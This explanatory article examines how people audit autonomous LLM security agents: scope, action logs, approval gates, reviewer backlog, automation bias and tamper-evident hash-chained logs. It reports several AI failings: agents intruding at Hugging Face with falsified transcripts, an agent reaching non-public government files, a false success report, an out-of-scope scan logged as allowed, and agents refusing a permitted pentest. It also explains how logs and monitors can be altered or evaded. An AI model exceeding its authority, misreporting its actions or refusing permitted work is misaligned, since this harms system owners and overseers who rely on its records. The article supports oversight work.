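# Human auditability of autonomous cybersecurity agents' actions

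## What security agents do and what it means to audit them

A security agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions to attack or defend computer systems without a person choosing each step. Organisations use them to find weaknesses in programs, test network defences, sort through alerts and respond to break-ins. Auditing an agent means checking, from evidence, what it did, what authority it acted under, why it acted and what effect it had. Its actions are auditable by humans to the degree that a person can do this and reach a conclusion that would hold up if disputed.

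Firewalls have acted without supervision for decades, but they follow written rules, so a reviewer can read the rule to learn why a firewall dropped a connection. An agent built on a language model chooses each step from the text it is given, including text its last step produced, so there is no rule to look up. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet bounded their authority or made their behaviour auditable. In 88 of the papers, the language model both planned the work and carried it out. Only 13 described a layer that constrains, audits or filters what the agent does. The review excludes preprint-only work and counts only what each paper explicitly describes, so systems in actual use may do somewhat better.

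### The vocabulary of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use against a system. The definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as faulty code, so a password rule that nobody enforces would count. An exploit is a use of a vulnerability that gives the attacker new access or a new privilege, which is a permission to do something such as read a file or create an account.

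Intruders often get in with few privileges and then look for more, a step that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as privilege escalation. Lateral movement means going from one machine to others on the same network. According to the *Lateral Movement* entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, intruders may do this with legitimate credentials and the operating system's own tools. This makes auditing harder, because the log line for a successful login can look the same whether an intruder or the account's owner typed the password.

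A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, made to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Most tests also look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one of them would, according to NIST's *penetration testing* entry. The scope of a test is the set of systems and actions that the owner has authorised. Testers and owners write it into the rules of engagement before work starts. Under NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry, this document lets the team carry out the activities it defines without asking again. The commands in a test and in a crime can be identical, so the scope matters a lot, whether or not technical controls enforce it.

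### A network with four exploits

An example network has three machines: a web server W, a file server F and a database D. An outsider can reach W, W can reach F and D, and F can reach D. Four exploits exist, and their technical details do not matter here.

| Exploit | From | To | Is the target in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | outside | W | yes |
| e2 | W | D | no |
| e3 | W | F | yes |
| e4 | F | D | no |

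The owner commissions a penetration test and authorises attacks on W and F only. Perhaps D holds live customer records. Nothing in the wiring enforces the owner's wish, since an agent that has taken W can reach D directly with e2, or go through F with e3 and then e4. (An attack graph is a formal drawing of this kind of situation.)

### The agent's loop

A language model on its own takes a prompt and returns a response. An agent puts the model in a loop of reading the current state, reasoning about it, calling a tool and reading the result. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman et al., 2025), which covers 274 papers, divides the loop more finely into perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection. Simple agents skip some of these stages, and others repeat a few of them many times within one plan.

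In the execution stage, the agent acts on the systems around it. An action log is the time-ordered record of an agent's commands, tool calls and their results, so it covers little beyond execution and observation. A transcript is the full text of one run, and it adds the instructions and the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that the model produces before acting.

In a penetration test of the example network, the agent starts outside with a goal and a statement of scope. It probes W, reads the output, infers that W has a weakness and uses e1. The next result shows that the agent has an account on W, from which it can see F and D. It uses e3 to get into F, stops and writes its report. At W, one tool call could have taken the agent out of scope, and that call would have had the same form as the permitted calls before it.

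A defending agent runs the same loop for a different purpose. Suppose an alert shows strange traffic coming from F. The agent reads the alert and the surrounding logs, concludes that an intruder probably controls F, cuts F off from the network and checks that the traffic has stopped. Research prototypes extend this loop. The agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) infers the state of the network from logs and alerts, then simulates several sequences of actions before it picks one. On real incident logs, it produced effective response plans 23% faster than the frontier models and earlier methods its developers compared it with. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes a system, tested on a 33-component enterprise network, in which one agent proposes a recovery action and another turns it into commands.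 A reviewer of that system has to trace each command back to a different agent's decision.

Isolating F cuts staff off from their files, and if the alert was false, the agent's action is the only harm done. This may be why Shahriar and colleagues found that defensive agents more often require human approval than offensive ones do. They grade autonomy in four levels. An agent at level 0 only recommends actions, and one at level 1 assists a human operator. At level 2, the agent runs parts of a workflow alone but stops for permission at critical points, called approval gates. At level 3, it works from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Pressure on defenders to give agents more autonomy is growing. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on 3 December that the agency wants quicker containment, tighter access controls and advance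 authorisation. When a person gives permission in advance, an auditor has to check whether the actual case fell within its terms.

### Five questions for an auditor

In general use, an audit is an independent review of records and activities to see whether controls are adequate and people followed policy; that is roughly the wording of NIST's *audit* entry. For a security agent the work comes down to five questions:

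1. What did the agent do?
2. Did it have the authority to do it?
3. Why did it do it?
4. What did the action change?
5. Can the auditor believe the record?

The first is harder than it looks, because a log can mention an action without recording enough detail about it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In the example network, if a log line shows that the agent connected to D but omits the source machine, the auditor cannot tell whether the connection was e2 or e4. Logs can also omit context. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets human approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the final email, the auditor cannot tell whether the agent was correcting a mistake or working around the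 policy.

To check whether an agent had authority to act, an auditor compares its actions with a stated rule. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent unless the claim specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim is true. "The agent stayed in scope" doesn't meet this standard. "Between Monday and Friday the agent attacked no machine except W and F, under version 2 of the scope, judging by the network logs" comes much closer to meeting it.

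Zhao allows an auditor to find a claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. One authenticated record of an attack on D contradicts the claim, even if half the other logs are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs proof that the records cover every relevant action and that each action complied. The agent's own log cannot provide that proof, so the auditor also needs a record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a network device that all traffic into D must cross. A log of the link from W to D would not be enough, since the agent could have reached D through F. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

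Approval needs the same care. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, a user's confirmation appears in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions holds no matching grant. The firm's policy required a grant, so its claim that a person approves every external email fails. None of the records can show what the user understood or intended when the confirmation appeared.

Asking why an agent took an action can mean asking why the surrounding system allowed it or why the agent chose it. On the first question, *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026), an opinion piece by an engineer at a bank, recommends that a separate policy layer decide whether to allow an action and record that decision, along with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval, so that nobody has to rely on the model's own reasoning. Frameworks differ on whether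 an audit should cover the second question. Nian and colleagues propose five audit questions, which cover what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy, but not the agent's reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by contrast, advises developers to log reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved.

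For security agents, the question seems worth keeping. If the agent attacks D because someone mistyped the scope document, the owner can fix the document. The owner has a much worse problem if the agent had the correct scope and attacked D anyway. The commands in the log would be the same in both cases.

To answer the fourth question, the auditor has to inspect the machines themselves, because a command can return a success message and still leave behind a new account or an altered setting that nobody intended. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) therefore describes a procedure that uses both the recorded trace and the final state of the environment to judge a finished run. The procedure saves both so that a second reviewer can judge the run again without repeating it.

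Nian and colleagues treat the fifth answer, the integrity of the evidence, as the foundation for the other four, because a record that looks complete deserves little trust if someone could have edited it unnoticed.

### Monitoring, explanation and model internals

Live monitoring watches an agent as it works so that someone can step in. It uses the same raw material as auditing, but an organisation can be good at one and poor at the other. Goli collects incidents from 2026 that show the difference. During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents four days later. An OpenAI agent also reached non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but Services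 Australia received no notice until 10 September, twelve weeks later.

Good monitoring gives auditors evidence if someone keeps the records. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents. Under the guidance, operators should monitor every operation, including tool calls and internal reasoning, and check agents' reports against system logs, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

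An explanation is an account of why a decision came out as it did. It can be clear and persuasive and still be wrong about the cause. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision. An auditor may use an explanation as one piece of evidence among several, but has to test it like the rest.

Researchers also study the internals of models, the numerical activity that turns an input into an output. That work might one day show how a model represents a limit on its authority, but the owner of the example network still could not use it to find out whether the agent connected to D on Tuesday. Nian and colleagues deliberately designed their framework to audit actions such as tool calls, file operations and approvals, not the model's hidden states. In their view, even a perfectly aligned model would be unauditable in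 a system that keeps poor records.

### Before, during and after the action

The timing of a review limits what it can find. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore has separate tests for reviewing the configuration before a run, the partial record during it and the complete record afterwards. The runs come from general agent tasks, not security work specifically, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well a reviewer of security agents would do.

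Before a run, a reviewer can read the agent's instructions, tools and permissions. In the example, this is enough to discover that the agent will be able to reach D from W, and to close that route. Reading them cannot show what the agent will do. Even finding excess permissions is difficult. Across 1,187 configurations, the best method, a language model acting as judge, scored 0.695 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1. Flagging every permission scored 0.601.

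During a run, a reviewer or an automatic check can stop an action before it takes effect. Nian and colleagues describe a check that examines each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The same research group built and tested the tool, and 48 chosen attacks make a small test, but the delay is much shorter than the seconds a model takes to respond. Predicting from a partial record whether a run will fail is less reliable. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is chance, the best early-warning methods in *CatchBench* averaged 0.818 on one collection of runs and 0.645 on another.

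After the run, the reviewer has the whole record, but the step that went wrong can still be hard to identify. On 126 runs known to have failed, the best method that Zhao and colleagues tested ranked the faulty step first 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random choice. The reviewer also cannot recover events that nobody recorded. If no device logged the traffic into D during the test, the owner may find D altered and be unable to tell whether the agent came from W or through F.

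## Why human review falls behind: speed, volume and attention

Even a complete record is useful only if somebody reads it. During the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026, AI agents took about 17,600 actions that investigators could later recover, over four and a half days. A practised reader could follow the average pace of one action every 22 seconds for about an hour, but the agents worked through every night and their pace was very uneven. On the busiest day they took 7,677 actions, an average of one every 11 seconds for 24 hours, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the IT company noze's summary of the official report.

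### ARTEMIS and the ten professionals

Some of the volume comes from how agents divide their work. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) had ten professional testers, six existing agents and their own new agent, ARTEMIS, test the live computer science network of a large university. The network had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets, and testers started with student-level access. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work at least ten hours, stay in scope and avoid destructive actions.

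ARTEMIS consists of a supervisor that keeps a task list, sub-agents that the supervisor starts for particular jobs, and a triage module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When a scan turns up something interesting, the supervisor immediately starts a sub-agent to investigate it and carries on with other work. People can't do this, and one of the strongest professionals noted a vulnerable server early on but never went back to it. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.82 on average, so anyone reading its log has to separate several investigations before judging any of them.

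The researchers ran ARTEMIS in two configurations. A1 used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout, while A2 used a mix of models from three companies for its supervisor and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for its sub-agents. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted, to match the time the professionals had. Valid findings earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
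|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, A2 | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, A1 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

A2 came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other three existing agents found nothing because two refused the task and one stalled early. Eight of the professionals submitted only valid findings, whereas nearly half of A1's reports were invalid or duplicates, even after the triage module had filtered them. In one false report, ARTEMIS said that default passwords had worked because the server returned a success code. The server had in fact returned the login page, with that code, after the login failed. A person looking at the screen would have seen this at once, but a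 reviewer with only the log line might well have agreed with the agent.

A1 cost $18.21 an hour and A2 cost $59, compared with about $60 for a professional. A2 came second, although Shahriar and colleagues' survey quotes that placing together with A1's $18 figure. Both agents' costs cover only model usage, not the member of the research team who watched each session live, ready to end it, or the member of the university's IT staff who watched the network logs. No agent left the scope. Live supervision was feasible here with at least one observer for each run, but an organisation with hundreds of agents could hardly provide that many observers.

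The test was shorter than most penetration tests, which take one to two weeks. The IT staff knew about it and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The samples were too small for statistical testing. The models date from 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

### Long runs, dead ends and scattered evidence

ARTEMIS splits its work into sessions so that it can keep going for 16 hours. At the end of each session, it summarises its progress, clears its working memory and resumes from the summary. An auditor who wants to know why it did something in the fourteenth hour has to find out which information the summary kept or left out.

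Parallel work can also involve far more than eight sub-agents. Roughly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most of their actions failed. An audit of whether agents stayed within their authority should include these failures, although someone who only wants to know what damage an attacker did may reasonably skip them. If the agent in the example network tries to attack D and fails, it has still gone out of scope, and the failed attempt may be the only evidence.

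Reviewers also cannot read some log lines without decoding them. At Hugging Face, the agents' traffic contained encoded data, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after decoding it. A reviewer who read every line without decoding it would have missed most of those secrets.

The evidence may also be spread across many machines. The Hugging Face agents established themselves on eleven machines in a single cluster. Several security tools raised alerts, but the company didn't raise their priority or connect them during the attack. The same can happen in a network of three machines. If an agent uses e4, it leaves traces on both F and D, and each trace may look like routine traffic to someone who sees only that one.

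### A backlog calculation

Suppose that actions arrive at a rate λ and a reviewer reads them at a rate μ. If λ is greater than μ, the number of unread actions after a time t is:

backlog = (λ − μ)t

A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action and never rests can review 120 actions an hour (μ). On 11 July, the busiest day at Hugging Face, actions arrived at about 320 an hour (λ). The reviewer's backlog at the end of that day would be (320 − 120) × 24, or 4,800 actions.

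When actions arrive more slowly than the reviewer reads, the backlog shrinks until it reaches zero, and the reviewer then has nothing to do. It's therefore better to track the backlog day by day over the whole intrusion, which lasted about 108 hours. The table assumes that actions arrive evenly within each day.

| Day | Actions | Reviewer's capacity | Unread at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 2,584 | 1,195 |
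| 10 July | 1,135 | 2,880 | 0 |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 2,880 | 4,797 |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2,880 | 5,809 |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 1,708 | 5,231 |

Using the average rate for the whole period, about 163 actions an hour, understates the backlog at roughly 4,700, because the reviewer can't use the idle hours of 10 July to review the next day's actions.

The delay in review matters more than the number of actions. A reviewer reading in order would reach the last action of 11 July at around 16:00 on 13 July, about 40 hours after it happened and almost two hours after the intrusion had ended. Three people reading around the clock, in nine eight-hour shifts, could have kept up on the busiest day. A company might pay for that during an emergency, but probably not for routine supervision of every agent it runs.

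Thirty seconds per action is also an optimistic estimate. A reviewer can seldom tell from a log line alone whether an action was proper, and has to know the scope, what the agent had learned by then and what the other agents were doing. If this raises the time per action to two minutes, 6,957 of the 7,677 actions are still unread at the end of 11 July. Actions that are harmless individually can also be harmful in combination. Among 17,613 actions there are about 155 million pairs, so a reviewer needs a way to find the combinations that matter without checking every one.

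Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) sorts the 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters, an average of 2.8 actions each. If a cluster takes as long to read as a single action, grouping cuts the total reading time from 147 hours to 52. At the same ratio, about 114 clusters an hour would have arrived on 11 July, and one reviewer working without breaks could just have kept up if each cluster took no more than 32 seconds to read. The grouping must also be right, because a harmful action inside a cluster labelled as routine scanning would go unread. Hugging Face did its own analysis with AI agents, which took hours instead of the usual days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

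### Approval gates and fatigue

An approval gate makes the agent wait for the reviewer, which prevents an unread backlog but slows the agent down. If every action in the Hugging Face sequence had needed approval and each decision had taken 30 seconds, the approvals would have taken at least 147 hours of continuous work. In practice, people tend to stop reading what they approve.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31 cases, some of which also involved automatic approval, the prompt contained too little information, such as a command without its effect on the files. The reports show ways that approval fails,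 but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails because they cover only incidents that somebody reported.

People who keep permission prompts on may not be exercising much judgement either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. An auditor who finds 200 approvals in a row therefore can't assume that anyone considered each action.

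Better prompts might help. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). They could instead show the policy that applies and the earlier actions that the new one builds on. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links an action to its history and cumulative consequence, whereas a conventional log would list the same facts chronologically. In the example network, this screen would show that a connection from F completes a route into D.

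To reduce the number of prompts, some tools ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of each step. In a simulation with 21,840 trials, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the important ones. An attack that split one payment into many small ones always succeeded when the policy set no limit on the total, because nobody was asked, and never succeeded when there was a limit. The simulation's model of human fatigue is an assumption, but this result doesn't depend on it.

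*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that for users of commercial agents, the only alternative to frequent permission prompts is often an AI reviewer they can barely control.

### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Security teams struggled to keep up with alerts long before they had agents. Analysts may receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a negligible share are real compromises, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). At 30 seconds each, 20,000 alerts would keep seven people busy around the clock. Analysts can therefore investigate only some of them, and real attacks get lost among the rest, a problem known as alert fatigue. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the example of the breach at the American retailer Target, where security products did raise alerts.

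Language models can take over some of the work. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The most common queries, at 31%, were for help understanding a command, and 22% were about writing or editing text. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) notes that the analysts in this study kept the decisions for themselves. The survey also describes a randomised trial by Microsoft with 149 novices. Those who had Microsoft's Security Copilot assistant worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate, but Microsoft was evaluating its own product and the trial wasn't blinded.

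These results measure how much an assistant helps analysts with their own work. Supervising an agent is a different task, because the person has to notice when the agent is wrong. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which draws on interviews with 25 people in security operations, identifies over-reliance on language models as a central concern.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Rejecting an agent's request usually takes more effort than approving it, because the reviewer has to work out what is wrong.

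It is less clear how far this applies to trained analysts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on work that resembled their own. Three of the nine that found bias also did this, and their effects were much weaker. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. After adjustment for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, the West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice on easy tasks.

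Training and a stake in the result seem to protect people. But an analyst who has to answer hundreds of prompts in a shift has an expert's knowledge and nearly the same incentive to finish quickly as a crowd worker, so the favourable studies may not apply.

### Approving actions or supervising policies

Most designs for attacking agents have no approval gate. Shahriar and colleagues classified 39 of 47 offensive systems as fully autonomous, compared with 5 of 35 defensive ones. They conclude that 17.0% of the offensive systems and 85.7% of the defensive ones keep some approval gate, but that counts every system below full autonomy, including many that only advise or assist an operator. Five of the 47 offensive designs and 10 of the 35 defensive ones carry out parts of a workflow alone and stop at critical points. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) use a similar scale in *A Survey of Agentic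 AI and Cybersecurity* and describe the most autonomous systems as hard to audit.

Some practitioners think that people should stop approving individual actions. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), from its coverage of this year's Black Hat security conference, points out that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. Instead, people would write rules, software would apply them to every action, and people would review the exceptions and revise the rules. Enforcing a rule doesn't depend on a person's attention, and a reviewer can read the rule in advance. In the example network, a rule that blocks the tester's traffic into D would stop both e2 and e4 at any hour, however many agents were running.

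However, a rule covers only the cases its author thought of. Earlier research cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. The split payments in the simulation are an example, since each payment complied with the policy. An agent also repeats any mistake in a rule as fast as it acts, whereas a person who must approve actions at least has a chance to notice something odd.

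This is a good reason to keep gates where a mistake would be hard to undo. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends deciding how much autonomy an agent should have separately for each kind of action. His example is an agent that removes fraudulent emails from staff mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but one wrong deletion may permanently destroy a legitimate message. For each kind of action, he recommends that security leaders record the agent's level of autonomy, who is accountable for the action, where a person can approve or reverse it, and when the permission expires.

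One person could manage the workload if the policy sent them only a small share of actions. At one action in a hundred, they would have had 77 decisions to make on 11 July. Allowing five minutes for each, enough to read some context, the work would have taken about six and a half hours. Choosing the right actions to send is harder. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that an agent's own claim about where a request came from is not a reliable reason to skip the approval prompt, so the choice has to rest on something the agent doesn't control, such as the machine it is trying to reach.

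Waiting is also risky for defensive agents. If a request to isolate a machine goes unanswered for 15 minutes, an attacker working at the 11 July rate takes about 80 more actions. But isolation can also do harm, which Shahriar and colleagues give as the reason fully autonomous response is still uncommon. When developers let defensive agents act, they generally restrict them to low-risk work such as sorting alerts.

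Isolating a machine is reversible, so the owner of the example network could let the agent cut off F immediately for up to an hour while a person confirms or cancels the decision. Wiping F would still need approval first. But even an hour without files may be dangerous in a hospital, though it may only be a nuisance in an office. An intruder who learned that a false alert is enough to isolate F could also use the agent to cause an outage. The owner therefore has to decide for each machine, before any attack, what evidence justifies isolation. An auditor can then check whether the alert met that condition, which is far less work than reading everything the agent did.

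## Keeping a record that an auditor can trust

An auditor checking whether an alert justified isolating F, or whether an agent stayed in scope, depends on records made at the time. Most of these records come from the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the action log. The auditor also needs other records to compare with the harness's log, and a way to tell whether anyone has changed any of the records since.

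### Six layers of evidence

Suppose the agent uses e3 to get from W into F during the penetration test of the example network. Six kinds of record are relevant to this action.

| Layer | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and scope | Version 2 of the scope permits attacks on W and F | Whether the agent attacked anything |
| Written reasoning | The agent's stated plan to look for a way into F | Whether that plan really produced the action |
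| Tool calls | The command and the reply, as the harness wrote them | What other programs the command started |
| Operating-system and network telemetry | A process on W opened a connection to F, and a session began on F | The purpose of the connection |
| Approvals | A named person permitted attacks on F until Friday | What that person understood |
| State of F before and after | F has an account that an earlier snapshot lacks | When the account appeared and which action created it |

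Accurate records of tool calls and telemetry can still omit what caused an agent to act. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that reads a hostile web page and then plants a backdoor. The harness logs a successful call to run a script, and a system monitor logs a process writing to a file, but neither log shows that the page changed what the agent was doing. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of a deleted file, where the log entry looks the same whether the instruction came from a user or a poisoned document.

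A useful record therefore includes what the agent had read. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records eight things about each action: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources and environment behind it, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out written reasoning because that reasoning varies between models, raises privacy and property concerns, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. A security agent's reasoning is probably still worth keeping, because the text before an attack on D may show that the agent had misread the scope.

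### Joining the layers

Six records of one action help only if the auditor can tell that they concern the same action. The simplest way to show this is for the harness to give each action an identifier and pass it to the permission server and the network devices, so they can include it in their own logs. For another email in Zhao's teaching example, the permission server logs at 10:02:11 that a user approved one recipient and one attachment, which it identifies by a hash (a short number computed from the file). At 10:02:15 the mail gateway logs a delivery with the same recipient and hash. Both logs match the agent's own log, so this email complied with the policy.

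The policy in this example requires approval before sending, so checking compliance also depends on accurate clocks. If the permission server's clock had run five seconds fast, the approval would have appeared to come after the delivery. Machines in a test should synchronise their clocks with a common source, and an auditor should know how far apart the clocks can drift.

Operating systems don't normally log an agent's identifiers, so *AgentSight* links system events to agents in three other ways: it traces each process back to the agent that started it, looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matches file names and addresses in the reply with those in the events. In one test this reduced 521 events to 37. Timing is the weakest of these clues when agents work in parallel, because two of ARTEMIS's sub-agents could easily receive replies within the same half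 second. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each keep a separate log, so following one request means joining several logs. A shared identifier passed from agent to agent would let an auditor join them directly. The joined records can also form a provenance graph, which shows which process, file, message or connection led to which.

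Matching records doesn't always show who acted. In another part of Zhao's example, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. A person might have used the same account, so nobody can tell who sent the fourth. The owner of the example network can avoid this problem by giving the agent accounts on W and F that nobody else uses.

### Hash chains and checkpoints

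Auditors also need to know whether anyone has edited a log since the harness wrote it. A hash chain makes edits visible. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short number, and its design makes it infeasible to find different data with the same result. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is log entry i (unrelated to the exploits e1 to e4), ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is an agreed starting value.

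Suppose a log of three entries shows that the agent went out of scope. In this simplified example, each entry is a number. Its hash is found by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry's number, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses 100 as the previous hash. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, because anyone could find a different entry that gives the same hash under this simple formula.

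| Entry | Original text | Number | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens a session on W | 215 | 315 | 315 |
| 2 | Agent connects from W to D | 482 | 247 | 251 |
| 3 | Agent writes its report | 733 | 390 | 514 |

If someone changes D to F in the second entry, its number becomes 486, and an auditor who recomputes the hash gets 251 instead of the 247 in the log. If the editor has also replaced 247, the third entry's hash comes out as 514, but the log still has 390. The editor can replace 390 too, which makes the log consistent again. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of 390 that the editor couldn't change.

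A signed checkpoint gives an auditor an outside copy of the log's hash to check the log against. At intervals, the logging system signs the latest hash with a private key and sends it somewhere the agent can't reach. The key must also be out of the agent's reach, or an agent that rewrote the log could sign the new version. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026) lists other places to record the hash, including a trusted timestamping service, write-once storage and a public log. The paper also tests NeuroSploit, dos Santos's own penetration-testing agent. Its hash chain caught altered, removed and reordered entries, but external checkpoints existed only as a design, so dos Santos scores the tool as partly meeting the requirement.

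Bindschaedler and colleagues measured what each protection adds by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last entry, which has no successor to expose the change. Committing to entries in batches of 100 caught those too. Only external checkpoints revealed a fork, in which the log's owner shows auditors two different histories, each internally consistent.

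An intruder who takes over the logging machine can still rewrite everything logged since the last checkpoint, and nobody can trust what the machine writes from then on. At the average rate on the busiest day at Hugging Face, a checkpoint every 100 entries would leave up to 19 minutes of activity exposed. More frequent checkpoints cost more, but the researchers estimate that publishing one per 100 entries on a cheap public blockchain costs only $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit and recommend a blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party.

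The agent shouldn't be able to write to the log's storage at all. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the log on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, along with the software that allows or refuses each tool call. This machine can record only the calls that pass through it, so the owner has to close every other route to the tools. Its administrator could also rewrite the log, and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator controls the log.

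Missing entries are harder to detect than altered ones. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes numbering the entries on each channel in order, so that a jump from 41 to 43 reveals a missing entry. This works only for channels that are being recorded.

### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain shows that an entry has not changed since the harness wrote it, but not that the entry was true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by making a harness write false records as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The harness's hash chain verified correctly on all 28. Similar errors can also occur without deliberate tampering. When NeuroSploit was given a main target outside its signed permission, it scanned the target anyway and logged the start of the test as allowed,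 an entry that even a perfect hash chain would preserve.

Omissions also happen by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. The harness had rejected those calls without logging them or the rejection. A security agent's rejected attempt to attack D could disappear in the same way. Records are sometimes falsified deliberately as well. About 7% of the transcripts examined after the Hugging Face intrusion contained falsified passages, all small in scale, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

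Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered records. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, and panels of three people, deciding by majority, recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

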